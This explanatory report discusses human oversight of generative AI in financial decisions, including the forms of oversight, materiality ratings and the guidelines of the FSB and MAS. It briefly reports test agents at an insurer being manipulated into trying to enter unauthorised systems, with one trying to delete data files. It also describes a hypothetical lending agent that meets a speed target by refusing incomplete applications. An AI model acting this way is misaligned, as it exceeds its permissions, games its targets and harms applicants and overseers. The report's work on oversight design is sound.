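# Human oversight of generative AI in binding financial and compliance decisions

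## Binding decisions, advisory uses and what generative AI does in finance

Generative AI is software that produces text, code or images in response to a request. Banks, insurers, brokers and asset managers now use it widely, and human oversight refers to how people at those firms check, limit or stop what it does. How much oversight a use needs depends on what happens to the output. For example, a bank's compliance officer might use a language model to produce a two-page summary of a new rule. The officer reads the summary, checks the important passages in the rule itself, and decides what the bank has to change. The same bank might also use a language model to handle alerts from software that flags customers' transfers as possible money laundering. The model processes a customer's file, generates a note that the transfers fit the customer's line of business, and closes the alert without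 anyone reviewing the transfers again. If the model was wrong, the transfers continue and the bank may have failed to make a report that the law required.

Closing the alert is a binding decision, meaning one that has legal, financial or regulatory effect once made. More familiar examples are refusing a loan, executing a trade and filing a report with an authority. A closed alert is easy to overlook because its effect is that the firm doesn't file a suspicious activity report, which it must do when it suspects money laundering or other crime. In short, the rule is advisory-only use, which means that the AI supplies material to a person who does the work and makes the decision, and nothing the AI produces takes effect by itself.

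The same software can be advisory or binding, depending on how its output is used. A paragraph about a customer's transfers is advisory if an investigator reads it alongside the account statements and reaches her own conclusion, but binding if it ends in a field marked "close" that updates the case system. A rule summary also becomes binding if the bank loads the model's reading of a sanctions rule straight into the filter that blocks payments, because a misread threshold then stops real payments. A firm that approves an assistant once, as low-risk software for every purpose, has therefore classified the software instead of its uses.

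Case studies in the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) show that real deployments can fall close to the line between advisory and binding use. The Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, issued this consultation report in June. In one case, a commercial bank built an "AI Approver Assistant" for loans to small and medium-sized businesses. The tool extracts figures from the applicant's documents and drafts the credit narrative, which cuts the time needed to prepare a preliminary proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes. Credit approvers rated over 70% of the generated content as valuable reference material. Accuracy in extracting financial data was "over 80%", which is tolerable in a draft if the approver checks the figures against the accounts, but would be alarming if the figures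 alone set the terms of the loan.

An insurer in the same report gets about 4,000 requests a month for a preliminary view on whether it might cover a client. Its system now drafts each assessment in about 45 seconds, and the underwriting team reviews it. There is no formal application at that stage, so the draft doesn't decide whether the client is covered, but it does help the salesperson decide where to apply. A third firm, a large international bank, is harder to classify. Its AI looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules for detecting them, and the bank's fraud analysts must approve each rule before it goes live (human-in-the-loop). The approved rules then act on payments in a system that processes millions a day, far more than any analyst could examine.

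### How a language model produces text

Developers train a language model on an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well which piece of text comes next. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next word or fragment of a word, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Further training makes the answers more useful, and many current models work through intermediate steps before they reply. Generating a sentence does not involve looking anything up. After the words "the bank's capital ratio was", a figure such as 14.2% is a likely continuation whether or not the training text included that bank's accounts, because similar figures often follow similar words. Models tend to state facts correctly when those facts appear often in the training text, and are less reliable on obscure ones. Output that is fluent but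 false, or unsupported by the source it should be based on, is usually called a hallucination. False sentences can read just like true ones because the same process produces both. Training can make hallucination more likely if it rewards lucky guesses but not answers of "I don't know".

Every model also has a training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. If a regulator amended a rule in June, a model with a March cutoff may describe the old version as current. The standard remedy is retrieval, in which software searches a rulebook, a filing database or a market data feed and gives the results to the model, so that its answer draws on those documents and not just its training data. This helps a good deal and gives a reviewer something to check the answer against. But the search may return a superseded rule or last year's accounts, and the model can misread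 a correct document or add a detail that isn't in it.

A chatbot returns text and waits for the next message, while an AI agent plans and carries out several steps using tools such as databases or payment systems. The model writes an instruction in a fixed format, ordinary software executes it and feeds the result back, and the cycle continues until the task is done. The FSB's example from trading is scanning news, generating signals and then preparing execution instructions. An error in the first step can pass into all the later ones. Oversight depends largely on the agent's permissions, because an agent that can write to the case system can close an alert, while one that can only read customer files can at most produce a bad memo. Permissions also need testing. In tests at a large life insurer, agents could be manipulated into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one tried to delete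 data files. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) recounts this case from the FSB's final report, which replaced the June draft on 15 October 2026 and added material on agents.

### The parties, and what compliance covers

The firm that uses the AI makes the decision and owes the legal duties attached to it. The customer is affected by the decision, often without knowing that AI had a part in it. A supervisor, such as the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) in Britain, sets expectations for firms and can examine how they work. The AI supplier is usually a fourth party, because few financial firms train large models themselves. In the CCAF's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a University of Cambridge survey, 63% of industry respondents used internal workflows built on outside foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other software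 builds on. OpenAI was the most common source, used by 76% of industry respondents, ahead of Google at 57% and Anthropic at 35%.

The newest official survey in Britain is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth with the FCA. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reported that outside suppliers provide 53% of the systems that firms rate as high in materiality, meaning that a failure would matter greatly to customers, the firm or the market. Only 24% of firms said that they understood these third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). This can make human oversight harder, because a reviewer at such a firm can judge the output in front of her, but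 she and her colleagues may know little about the model that produced it and may not notice when the supplier changes it.

"Compliance" loosely means keeping a firm within the rules, and four parts of it matter here. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks establish who a customer is and what risk the customer poses. AI verifies documents and identities, and the binding step is to accept or turn away the customer. Transaction monitoring looks for signs of crime in payments and trades. Some medium and large firms told the FSB that they use generative tools in these investigations to connect information from several sources and write the investigative narrative. The binding step comes afterwards, when somebody closes the case or files a report.

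In regulatory reporting, firms send figures and statements to the authorities. Language models can pull data from scattered sources into a draft report. *Leveraging Large Language Models in Finance*, by Bagattini, Brière and colleagues, listed this among emerging uses after a workshop of 38 experts in June 2024. A draft is advisory until the firm submits it. Communications review covers what a firm tells clients and the public, and some large asset managers already run their marketing and disclosure documents through AI tools as part of the compliance check. Here the AI is a kind of reviewer, so it can fail by letting a misleading sentence through.

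### How far adoption has gone

In the British survey series, 58% of financial firms reported using AI in 2022 and about three-quarters in 2024, when insurers led with 95%, as Tech Monitor reported from the 118 responses that year. The 2026 edition puts adoption at 86%, according to *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026). These percentages include AI of every kind, such as fraud filters and credit models far older than chatbots. In 2024, foundation models made up only 17% of the uses that firms described, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024).

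The FSB's June account describes how each part of the financial sector uses AI but gives no percentages by sector. Banks have moved quickly in operations and risk management, using traditional AI for credit risk, document automation, fraud detection and internal controls. Insurers are replacing or supplementing older rule-based systems in claims handling, underwriting and fraud detection, at a pace that varies by country. In capital markets, large asset managers and systematic trading firms, whose strategies rely on rules and data, adopted AI early, mostly using machine learning that predates language models. Payment companies' use is strongest in onboarding customers and verifying their identities. Exchanges, clearing houses and other market infrastructure are still exploring many uses, such as spotting anomalous transactions and reconciling records, although some exchanges already use AI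 to monitor for market abuse.

Generative AI has spread first in work that produces documents for colleagues. Large firms use it to write code, search internal knowledge, and draft and summarise text. The experts at the 2024 workshop described the same pattern at an earlier stage. Their uses were mostly internal, and most of them saw the models as supplementing experts, not replacing them. Eight of 21 respondents said that their organisations already used language models in "financing and investment activities", the highest share of any area, while only three of 20 reported using them in communication with the public. But the financing category included extracting data from bank statements and tax forms, which is clerical work that supports a decision, so the category is a poor indicator of whether a model's output is binding.

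The FSB found that banks remain "more cautious" about core financial decisions in the front office, the part of a bank that lends, trades and deals with clients, than about uses in operations and risk management. The reasons are the higher risks and concerns about explainability (whether anyone can show why a system reached its result). Several banks have nonetheless built traditional AI models that approve or decline applications for credit cards and car loans. Such a model turns a defined set of inputs into a score, and the bank can compare past scores with the loans that later went bad. A language model produces open-ended text, which is much harder to test in that way.

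Firms show the same restraint in trading. The FSB saw little evidence of generative AI in fully autonomous trading, and fewer than one in ten firms in the 2026 British survey expected AI agents to execute trades within the next year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网, which drew on Financial Times reporting. By the same account, 80% of the surveyed firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. About 100 firms completed the full questionnaire and all the answers were self-reported, so the 80% may cover anything from a research assistant with a search tool to a system that moves money. *An eye on AI in financial services*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, discussed a global survey that found adoption less mature, with over half of firms experimenting with agents and around 21% past the pilot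 stage. The law firm thought those past the pilot stage were probably mostly financial technology companies with narrow, repeatable tasks.

Firms do not expect to stay this restrained. In April 2026, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability wrote to Parliament that the financial system had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk. She warned, however, that the risks were likely to grow, "potentially rapidly", as more firms planned to deploy advanced AI (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, now monitors the use of AI in banks' and insurers' core financial decisions and has asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets.

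## The forms of human oversight and how each works

Once a firm knows whether an AI's output will bind anyone, it has to decide what its staff do about that output and when. The Financial Stability Board's June 2026 draft lists six common forms of human oversight: human-in-the-loop, AI-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, human-in-command, the kill switch, and contestability, which gives customers a way to appeal. The list is open-ended, and a firm can use several forms at once. It doesn't include advisory-only use, presumably because a person makes the decision and the AI's output has no effect of its own.

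Human oversight remains the tenth of 12 voluntary practices in the FSB's final report in October, as DIGIT reported. The FSB strengthened its recommendations for AI agents, calling for more intensive oversight where the risk is higher and asking firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must get a person's approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters story. It also dropped the draft's suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and instead asks them to recognise that an agent reasons differently from a person and may pursue its goal in unexpected ways. In practice, a bank has to spell out limits for an agent that a manager could leave unsaid with an experienced loan officer.

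### Singapore's three-way scheme

The phrases "in the loop" and "out of the loop" are older than generative AI and were already common in debates about autonomous weapons. In January 2019, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Singapore released a scheme that adapted them for ordinary companies. *Singapore's AI Governance Framework* (2019), a summary from that year, ranks the scheme's three models by how much control people keep: human-in-the-loop, human-over-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop. The second edition, the Personal Data Protection Commission's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), followed in January 2020. It explains human-over-the-loop more fully and gives "human-on-the-loop" as another name for it.

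In the 2020 text, a human in the loop keeps full control, and no decision goes ahead unless that person acts to authorise it. A human over the loop supervises, and can take over or adjust the settings when something unexpected happens, as a driver changes a satnav's route because of a traffic jam. With the human out of the loop, the AI has full control and nobody can override it. The ride-hailing company Grab chose this approach for matching drivers to passengers because it makes more than 5,000 matches a minute and a poor match does little harm.

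A financial example in the same framework shows that one product can need two forms of oversight. Suade Labs sells software that prepares regulatory reports for financial institutions. It chose human-in-the-loop for the software's results, because interpreting them takes expert knowledge and a wrong report could be costly for the client. It chose human-over-the-loop for tuning the model, because some clients would rather have false alarms than missed problems and others prefer the reverse.

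The PDPC's framework is voluntary and covers every industry. It helps firms choose among the three forms of oversight by weighing the severity and probability of harm. The FSB's list has no counterpart to "out of the loop". For highly autonomous systems it includes human-in-command, in which a person still sets the limits. In January 2026 Singapore launched a separate framework for AI agents that emphasises human accountability, according to the law firm Rahmat Lim's *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). An update has since expanded the framework's guidance on human accountability, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit*.

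### One loan application

To see the differences, suppose a bakery asks a bank for £80,000 over five years, which would cost it about £1,600 a month. It has £4,000 a month available for debt payments and already pays £1,200 on an earlier loan. The bank wants the available cash to be at least 1.25 times the total repayments. The bakery passes comfortably, because £4,000 is 1.43 times the £2,800 total.

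The bank's language model counts the earlier loan twice because it appears under slightly different names in the bakery's accounts and credit report. This makes total repayments appear to be £4,000 and lowers the ratio to 1.0. The bank should refuse the new loan on those figures, but whether it does depends on who sees which information and when.

### Advisory-only use

Here the model produces a summary of the accounts and a list of the bakery's debts. The loan officer reads these alongside the documents, calculates the ratio and decides. Nothing happens to the application until she enters her decision, and the bank records it in the file with her reasons. A careful bank also keeps the model's summary so that it can trace later mistakes to the summary. The officer has a fair chance of spotting the duplicate, because she has to add up the debts herself and each document shows only one earlier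 loan.

That chance shrinks when she is busy. If she works from the summary without opening the accounts, she still does the arithmetic and signs the decision, but she takes the £2,400 for existing debt from the model. The bank's policy still describes this use as advisory, and the file looks the same as when she opened them. Omissions are harder to catch than errors, because a summary that leaves out a tax debt contains no suspicious figure for her to look up.

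### Human-in-the-loop

With a human in the loop, the model also proposes the decision, in this case to refuse because the ratio is 1.0 and the minimum is 1.25. It may draft the letter to the bakery too. The officer sees the proposal with its reasons and can approve it, reject it or send it back. The refusal takes effect when she approves it. The system records what the model proposed, who approved it and when, and any override. The FSB considers this form suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, and gives the approval of a health insurance claim as its example.

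This form is easy to confuse with advisory-only use because a person makes the final decision in both. Singapore's definition covers both. Its example is a doctor who uses AI to identify possible diagnoses of an unfamiliar condition and then makes the diagnosis, which is close to advisory-only use. The FSB's wording is narrower, referring to human approval of "all decisions made by AI". Under that wording, the officer approves or rejects a decision the AI has already made, rather than forming the judgement herself as she would in advisory-only use.

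If she has only the documents and a summary, she has to work out whether the bakery can afford the loan, but if she sees a proposed refusal, she is more likely to check it for mistakes. She will find none on the page, because the debts add up to £4,000, the division is correct and the bank's rule does require refusal. She will find the duplicate only if she goes back to the accounts and the credit report, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

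The order of events can show which form of oversight a bank actually uses. If the officer records her own view before seeing the model's proposal, she has formed a judgement, and the proposal serves as a second opinion. She is reviewing if she sees the proposal first. A bank can hide the proposal until she has entered her view, but it then loses much of the time the model would have saved.

The officer's review also depends on the information she gets with the proposal. The PDPC expects a human in the loop to get enough information for an informed decision, such as the factors behind the AI's output and their weights. A traditional credit-scoring model can often supply these. A language model can write a list of reasons, but it generates them like any other text, so they may not match what led to the proposal. Links to the exact lines in the accounts and the credit report would help her more,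 because two links to the same loan would expose the mistake.

When this form fails, it is usually because reviewers rubber-stamp, approving everything without really checking it. The FSB suggests that firms investigate staff who consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged, as well as overrides so frequent that they point to a general fault in the agent. But an approval rate alone is hard to interpret, because an officer who accepts 99% of proposals may be careless, or the model may be right 99% of the time. To tell which, the bank needs cases it already knows the model got wrong, the kind that experiments on reviewers rely on.

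### Human-on-the-loop

If the bank uses human-on-the-loop oversight, the system refuses the bakery's application within minutes, without anyone reading the file. A supervisor watches a screen that shows alerts and the number of applications approved and refused. She can open a case, reverse the decision or change the system's settings. The system logs every decision with the data behind it, and should also log her interventions.

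This form of oversight depends on what alerts the reviewer to a case. One trigger the FSB mentions is a low confidence score, which estimates how likely an answer is to be right. Its main example is a customer-service chatbot that handles routine questions by itself and alerts staff when software detects frustration in the customer's messages, or when more requests arrive than the chatbot can handle. Both alerts are sensible, but neither is triggered when a customer politely accepts a wrong answer.

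The bakery's application has the same problem. A bank might send its supervisor every application with a ratio between 1.2 and 1.3, since those are close calls. The bakery's false ratio of 1.0 is well below that range, so the system treats the application as a clear refusal. A person would review it only if it happened to be sampled in a periodic check of ordinary cases.

On the other hand, a supervisor can see patterns that an officer who approves one file at a time can't. If the model counts a loan twice whenever two documents name it differently, the refusal rate will rise for businesses that already have a loan. The supervisor may notice the rise, but by then some applicants will have borrowed elsewhere or given up. She can reverse a refusal after a week, but a payment to a fraudster may be gone within the hour, so this form of oversight suits decisions that a firm can undo.

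The FSB's draft recommends that firms using agents define triggers for switching between forms of oversight, based on performance or user requests. The bank could let refusals go out automatically as long as supervisors reverse fewer than, say, one in a hundred of those they sample, and go back to requiring approval for each refusal if the rate rises above that.

### AI-in-the-loop

AI-in-the-loop, the least familiar term on the FSB's list, partly reverses human-in-the-loop, as AI helps the people doing the oversight monitor how another system performs. The FSB gives the example of staff responding to AI-generated alerts, and expects that firms may need this form of oversight as their number of AI uses grows. The definition is loose, because the FSB also describes AI as a "supportive layer for decision-making", which could cover a good deal of advisory use.

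In the bakery's case, a second program might compare the model's list of debts with the credit report and flag two loans that have the same balance and start date. A loan officer then opens the file and corrects the ratio. The bakery never hears of the mistake if the check runs before the letter goes out, but if the check runs overnight, after the letter has gone, the bank has to withdraw a refusal. AI-in-the-loop is better understood as an addition to another form of oversight, because it doesn't determine when a decision takes effect. The record should show what the second program checked, what it flagged and what the officer did in response.

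A second check adds less protection if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. If one loan appears under different names in two documents, a second language model that reads those documents may also count it as two loans. A simple rule that matches balances and dates would catch the duplicate despite the different names, but would miss it if the balance had changed between the documents. People also tend to check only what the alerts flag, so unflagged files get even less attention than they did before the alerts were introduced.

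### Human-in-command

In this form of oversight, people decide what an AI agent may do before any business applies for a loan. A bank's credit committee might allow the agent to decide on business loans of up to £100,000, forbid it to change customers' records, and require it to stop if refusals pass a set level. Within those limits, the agent's decisions take effect at once, without individual review. The committee sees totals, test results and incident reports, and it can narrow the agent's authority or end its use. The most important record is of the limits, including who set them and why. The system's logs show whether the agent kept to them.

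The FSB describes this as high-level oversight for AI with a lot of autonomy, such as agents. This oversight protects the bakery only if someone on the committee foresaw the kind of mistake that affects it. A rule that the agent may approve loans but must send every refusal to an officer would help, and would put a human back in the loop for refusals. The approval triggers in the FSB's final report work this way, with people in command deciding where someone must be in the loop.

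Limits written in advance may not cover everything an agent does. Suppose the bank tells its agent to complete every application within an hour. The agent could meet that target by refusing any application that lacks a bank statement instead of asking for the statement. This would break no rule, and the committee's report would show excellent processing times. Limits also go out of date when the bank changes its products or the supplier changes the model, so the committee has to review them regularly.

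### The kill switch

A kill switch lets a person halt or restrict an AI system while it is running. The FSB includes everything from complete shutdown, which firms can use to disable algorithmic trading, to a gradual handover of the work back to people. The person operating the switch usually sees an alarm or a pattern of complaints, not an individual output. The switch affects only later decisions, so if the bank stops its lending system on Thursday, its refusal of the bakery's loan on Tuesday still stands until somebody reopens the case. The bank therefore needs to record who stopped the system, on what evidence, and which decisions the system made after the fault began.

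Stopping an AI system can itself cause harm. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) cover a February meeting of people from banks, technology companies and universities, who spoke for themselves and not their employers. Some questioned whether kill switches could disrupt critical functions, for example if shutting off one system impeded payments across the financial system. Members also discussed how agents may shorten decision times so much that the usual steps for escalating a problem cannot keep up. Those working on novel applications of AI suggested that firms define circuit breakers in advance for some higher-risk uses. A circuit breaker can act faster than a person, but it can also stop a healthy system if its threshold is badly set.

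A lending system is easier to stop than a payment system, but applications keep arriving and somebody has to assess them. If the bank's officers have only approved proposals for three years, they may be slow or out of practice. The FSB's final report counts the loss of staff skills among the risks of AI, as DIGIT noted. Switching off only part of the system would leave officers with much less work. The bank could keep automatic approvals running and pass only refusals to its officers, which would still address the bakery's problem.

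### The customer's right to contest

Contestability lets customers challenge a decision after it has taken effect. The FSB's example is a customer who appeals a loan denial because she suspects unacceptable bias. The bank's reviewer sees the appeal and, in a good process, the original documents. The reviewer can uphold or overturn the denial, and should record the reasons and report any error to the team responsible for the model.

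In the bakery's case this could be the best check, because the owner knows she has only one loan. But she needs to see the figure the bank used. She will learn very little if the letter only mentions "existing commitments". If it puts her current repayments at £2,400 a month, she will see the mistake immediately. The reviewer also needs independence, because if he reads the same summary, with the same duplicate in it, he will probably confirm the refusal.

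Appeals also catch only the errors that hurt customers. Hardly anyone complains about a loan that the bank should have refused, and many people who are unfairly refused try another lender instead of appealing. The gap is wider in anti-money-laundering work, because when a model wrongly closes an alert on a criminal's account, the customer who might know about the mistake has a strong reason not to report it. Firms therefore can't rely on complaints to measure how often their systems are wrong.

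### What makes a check real

The consortium's members did not agree on what "human in the loop" means or whether it is enough. Some explored how to interpret the term as systems become more autonomous, and members thought the arrangement could come under strain as firms adopt agents and move AI from the back office into dealings with the market. The Bank of England minutes record a question about consistent definitions where a use spans several sectors. One member warned against sector-specific definitions because AI suppliers sell to all sectors. Another expected errors to become hard to detect, so firms might have to monitor a system's components in real time as well as its outputs.

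Because people disagree about what "human in the loop" means, a bank that assures its supervisor that it has one may have an officer who assesses each bakery afresh, or one who clicks "approve" 200 times a day. Even someone who watches a dashboard might count under a generous reading. The FSB calls oversight meaningful if people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and nominal if it exists to tick a box.

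The loan officer has authority if she can reject the model's proposal and the rejection stands. Small design details can undermine this. If approval takes one click but an override needs a written explanation and a manager's signature, the bank has made agreement easier, whatever its policy. Targets also encourage agreement. A bonus for the number of files closed is difficult to combine with the FSB's recommendation to measure staff on the quality of their oversight decisions.

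Firms can easily calculate how much time a reviewer has for each decision, so they have little excuse for ignoring it. An officer who handles 120 applications in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each, without breaks. In that time she can read a proposal and perhaps look up one figure, but she can't go through a year of bank statements. A bank that sets this pace has in effect decided that she will rely on the model for most of what she approves.

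She also has to understand small-business lending and know how this model tends to go wrong. For instance, it can count one debt twice when it appears under different names. The FSB wants staff to understand a system's capabilities and limitations. It also recommends that firms assign monitoring to people who did not design or build the system, to keep it objective. Those people will need training because they start out knowing less about the system than its builders do.

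The officer also needs the bakery's original accounts and credit report, because a summary of them can contain the error she is looking for. Access to these documents and time to read them are probably the hardest conditions to do without. Even an experienced officer with full authority can't find the duplicate loan if she has only the model's list, or if she has no time to open the documents.

Finally, the officer should record her reasons whether or not she agrees with the model. The FSB suggests that firms track overrides, analyse them for patterns and use the results to improve both the AI and the oversight. But override records don't include cases where an officer wrongly accepted the model's output. A short note such as "checked debts against credit report, one loan, £1,200" takes a few seconds to write and shows a later reviewer what the officer checked. Writing it would almost certainly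 have made her notice that the model's figure was £2,400.

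## How the stakes of a decision determine the form of oversight

A loan officer may need half an hour to check one applicant's accounts, and no bank can spend that long on everything its AI produces. Financial firms usually decide what to check closely through a materiality assessment, in which they rate each use of AI by how much an error would matter and match the controls to the rating. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, has described this process in some detail. It published draft guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 and issued the final version on 7 October 2026.

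### From an inventory to a rating

A firm first has to find out where it uses AI. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the MAS draft covers models, systems and use cases. A model turns data and assumptions into an output such as an estimate or a recommendation, a system combines one or more models with other components, and a use case is the real situation in which the firm applies them. A calculator that only follows fixed rules doesn't count as AI. In the bakery's case, the draft would cover the language model that listed the debts but not the division that produced a ratio of 1.0. The firm records each use in an inventory and keeps it up to date.

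The firm then rates each entry on at least three factors: impact, complexity and reliance. Impact means the consequences for the firm, its customers and others if the AI fails, according to *From principles to practice*, a guide to the draft by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Complexity depends on the technology, the data and what the firm uses them for. Reliance depends on how much autonomy the AI has and how closely people oversee the process it supports. MAS had already used these factors in a 2024 information paper for banks, according to a summary on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles.

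In the draft, MAS asks firms to assess materiality both before taking their controls into account (inherent materiality) and after (residual materiality). MAS leaves the scoring method to each firm, so suppose that a bank uses a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high) for the system that refused the bakery. Impact is 3, because a refusal can stop a small business from expanding or put it out of business. Complexity is 2, because a language model has to match debts across documents that name them differently, but the arithmetic afterwards is easy. Reliance is 3, because the system sends refusals without anyone reading the file. The bank rates the inherent materiality as high.

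The bank then adds two controls. An officer must approve every refusal with the accounts and credit report open, and a simple program looks for loans with matching balances and dates. The bank tests both controls on old applications in which it has planted duplicate debts. If they catch most of the duplicates, the bank might lower the residual rating to medium. Its risk committee then compares that rating with the amount of risk the board has agreed to accept. If the rating is still too high, the committee can add controls, limit the system to smaller loans or keep it out of use.

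Under the draft, the rating affects the officer's review and also determines how thoroughly the bank tests the system and how well it must be able to explain the results. A high-risk use also needs a contingency plan. If the same language model only summarises accounts for an officer who then does her own calculation, reliance might be 1 and the bank would need fewer controls. The model therefore needs two entries in the inventory, one for each use.

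A firm can easily count its reviewers twice. The reliance score already reflects human oversight, so a bank with an approving officer might score it at 1. If the bank then lists the same officer as a control, it lowers the rating again, although she still has only four minutes for each file. It is safer to score inherent reliance as if there were no review, then give the review credit only for the errors it catches in tests.

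### The argument over complexity

The way a firm combines the three scores can matter as much as the scores themselves. A basic tool that reads one figure from a form and refuses every loan applicant below a threshold scores 3 for impact, 1 for complexity and 3 for reliance, an average of 2.3. A set of AI agents that sorts a bank's internal research library might score 1 for impact, 3 for complexity and 3 for reliance. The averages are the same, even though a fault in the first tool wrongly denies people loans and a fault in the second misfiles some reports.

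ASIFMA (2026), a trade association with about 150 member firms in Asia's financial markets, told MAS in January that most of its members did not want complexity to be a primary factor in rating risk. They argued that a simple model can be high-risk if it materially affects clients, and a complex internal tool can be low-risk. They also thought complexity would become less useful if firms had to treat every AI agent as complex. ASIFMA wanted the rating to depend mainly on impact and reliance, with the technology as a secondary factor that could modify it.

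The objection is convincing about impact, but complexity does help a firm judge how likely an error is and how hard it would be to notice. A bank can compare an ordinary credit score with thousands of past loans. It has no such record for a paragraph of free text, and an agent that takes ten steps can go wrong at more points than a tool that takes one. A sensible compromise would let impact and reliance set a minimum rating, which complexity could raise but never lower. The simple refusal tool would then stay in the top group, and complexity alone would not put the research agents there.

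### Severity and probability

A bank can't tell from a rating of "high" whether an officer must approve each refusal or a supervisor can watch a dashboard. Singapore's older framework for companies in every industry, issued by the PDPC in 2020, addresses that choice more directly. It uses a four-cell matrix in which the severity and probability of harm are each high or low. A company places a decision in one of the cells and then considers how much human involvement the decision needs.

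The PDPC illustrates this with an online shop that uses AI to recommend food products. A poor recommendation does little harm because the shopper decides what to buy, so the shop can let the AI make recommendations without human oversight even if many are poor. The framework doesn't prescribe a form of oversight for each cell. Under the framework, companies should also consider whether the harm is reversible and whether it is feasible for a person to take part in the decision.

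In finance, severe but rare errors are the most difficult to oversee. Suppose one system makes a $1,000 error in 10% of cases and another makes a $100,000 error in 0.1% of cases. Both have an expected loss of $100 per case. A reviewer of the first system sees an error in about every tenth case and has reason to stay alert. A reviewer of the second may approve a thousand correct outputs before seeing a wrong one, and by then approval has probably become a habit. Two systems with the same expected loss can therefore need different controls, and human review alone is a weak control for the second.

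The matrix has the advantage of leaving out reliance, so a company judges what could go wrong before deciding how far to rely on the AI. Under the three-factor method, the company's existing level of oversight helps determine how risky the use appears, which can make a weak arrangement seem to justify itself. But the matrix is much cruder in other respects. It has only two levels on each axis, and it covers only harm to the individual, so it would miss a regulatory report that misleads the authorities without hurting any particular customer.

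### Singapore's final guidelines

The final MAS guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies, and firms can adapt their approach to their own risk profile, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). MAS expects firms to strengthen oversight by making clear who is accountable, manage AI risks throughout the life cycle, and manage the risks of third-party AI, all in proportion to the risk. The guidelines are not law, but after the draft was published, Hogan Lovells expected that MAS would be more likely to examine firms' AI governance in routine inspections, so a bank that ignored the guidelines would probably have to explain why.

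The timetable is the clearest change from the draft, which proposed a 12-month transition period for everything. Firms should now meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027, and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028, according to *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* (Tan, 2026). The regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert says the earlier date covers oversight by boards and senior managers and the systems for managing AI risk, while the later one covers life-cycle controls and capability.

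The draft placed the inventory and the materiality assessment under risk management systems, and human oversight under life-cycle controls. If the final version keeps that division, a bank could rate its automatic refusals as high-risk in October 2027 and have another year before MAS expects the full human oversight that the rating calls for. This order makes sense because a bank needs the ratings to choose its controls, but a bank that discovers a dangerous use in 2027 would be unwise to wait the extra year to add that oversight.

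ASIFMA had asked for a longer or phased timetable, with more time for complicated areas such as the inventory, life-cycle controls and third-party AI. It did not oppose 12 months outright, provided MAS supplied checklists and templates. By then MAS had published a practical toolkit, released in March 2026 and written with a consortium of 24 banks, insurers, capital-market firms and others. Its main handbook has 17 recommendations for putting the guidelines into practice.

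Several of ASIFMA's other objections concerned the burden of applying the same process to trivial uses. It wanted a full inventory entry only for uses that could meaningfully affect customers or operations, and a shorter one for the rest. It asked whether several agents that run on one underlying system need separate entries, which could make an inventory unmanageable. It also saw no need for firms to document how they select AI for low-risk applications. These concerns are fair, but a firm has to identify a use and review it briefly before it can call it low-risk. Requiring a short entry for every use, and a full assessment only for uses that affect a customer, a payment or a regulator, would largely meet these objections.

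ASIFMA also opposed a compulsory new committee for firms with material AI risk, because most firms already have risk or cybersecurity committees that could do the work. It asked when MAS expects firms to use a kill switch to shut a system down immediately, and when they could take milder steps, such as limiting the transaction rate or disabling one function. It added that a kill switch may not be feasible for some system designs. The milder steps are often better for a lending system.

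The disagreement over suppliers is more serious. ASIFMA said that most firms wanted the guidelines to cover only AI they buy themselves, not AI that a supplier uses in the background to provide another service. It argued that firms can't control or even see much of this AI, and that suppliers often change their products without notice. MAS nonetheless raised third-party AI from one of 12 life-cycle controls in the draft to one of its four key expectations. Hogan Lovells read the draft as making a firm fully accountable for the AI it deploys, whoever built it. That position is more useful to a customer whose loan the bank refuses, because the customer has no contract with the supplier.

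The final guidelines cover AI agents, but more detailed guidance may follow. Tan reported that MAS intends to consult the industry in 2027 about what else firms need for agents. MAS has also discussed a framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, which covers how firms authorise an agent's actions, when human oversight starts and what they record about important decisions. In August 2026, MAS did not commit to making this framework mandatory, according to Fintech News Singapore.

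### Hong Kong and the United States

MAS lets each firm rate the risk of its own uses, but Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) has rated some uses itself. In a November 2024 circular on generative AI language models, the SFC told the firms it licenses that it generally treats investment recommendations, advice and research for clients as high-risk uses. These uses require human-in-the-loop oversight, in which a person reviews the model's output for factual accuracy before it reaches the client, even if the firm itself would rate the risk as low.

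A fixed category is harder to manipulate than a rating, because the team that wants to launch a product often supplies the facts for its assessment and has a reason to understate the impact. But a category can be too broad. A two-line summary of yesterday's share prices and a recommendation to sell a pension fund's largest holding may both count as research for clients, though a mistake in the second would do far more damage.

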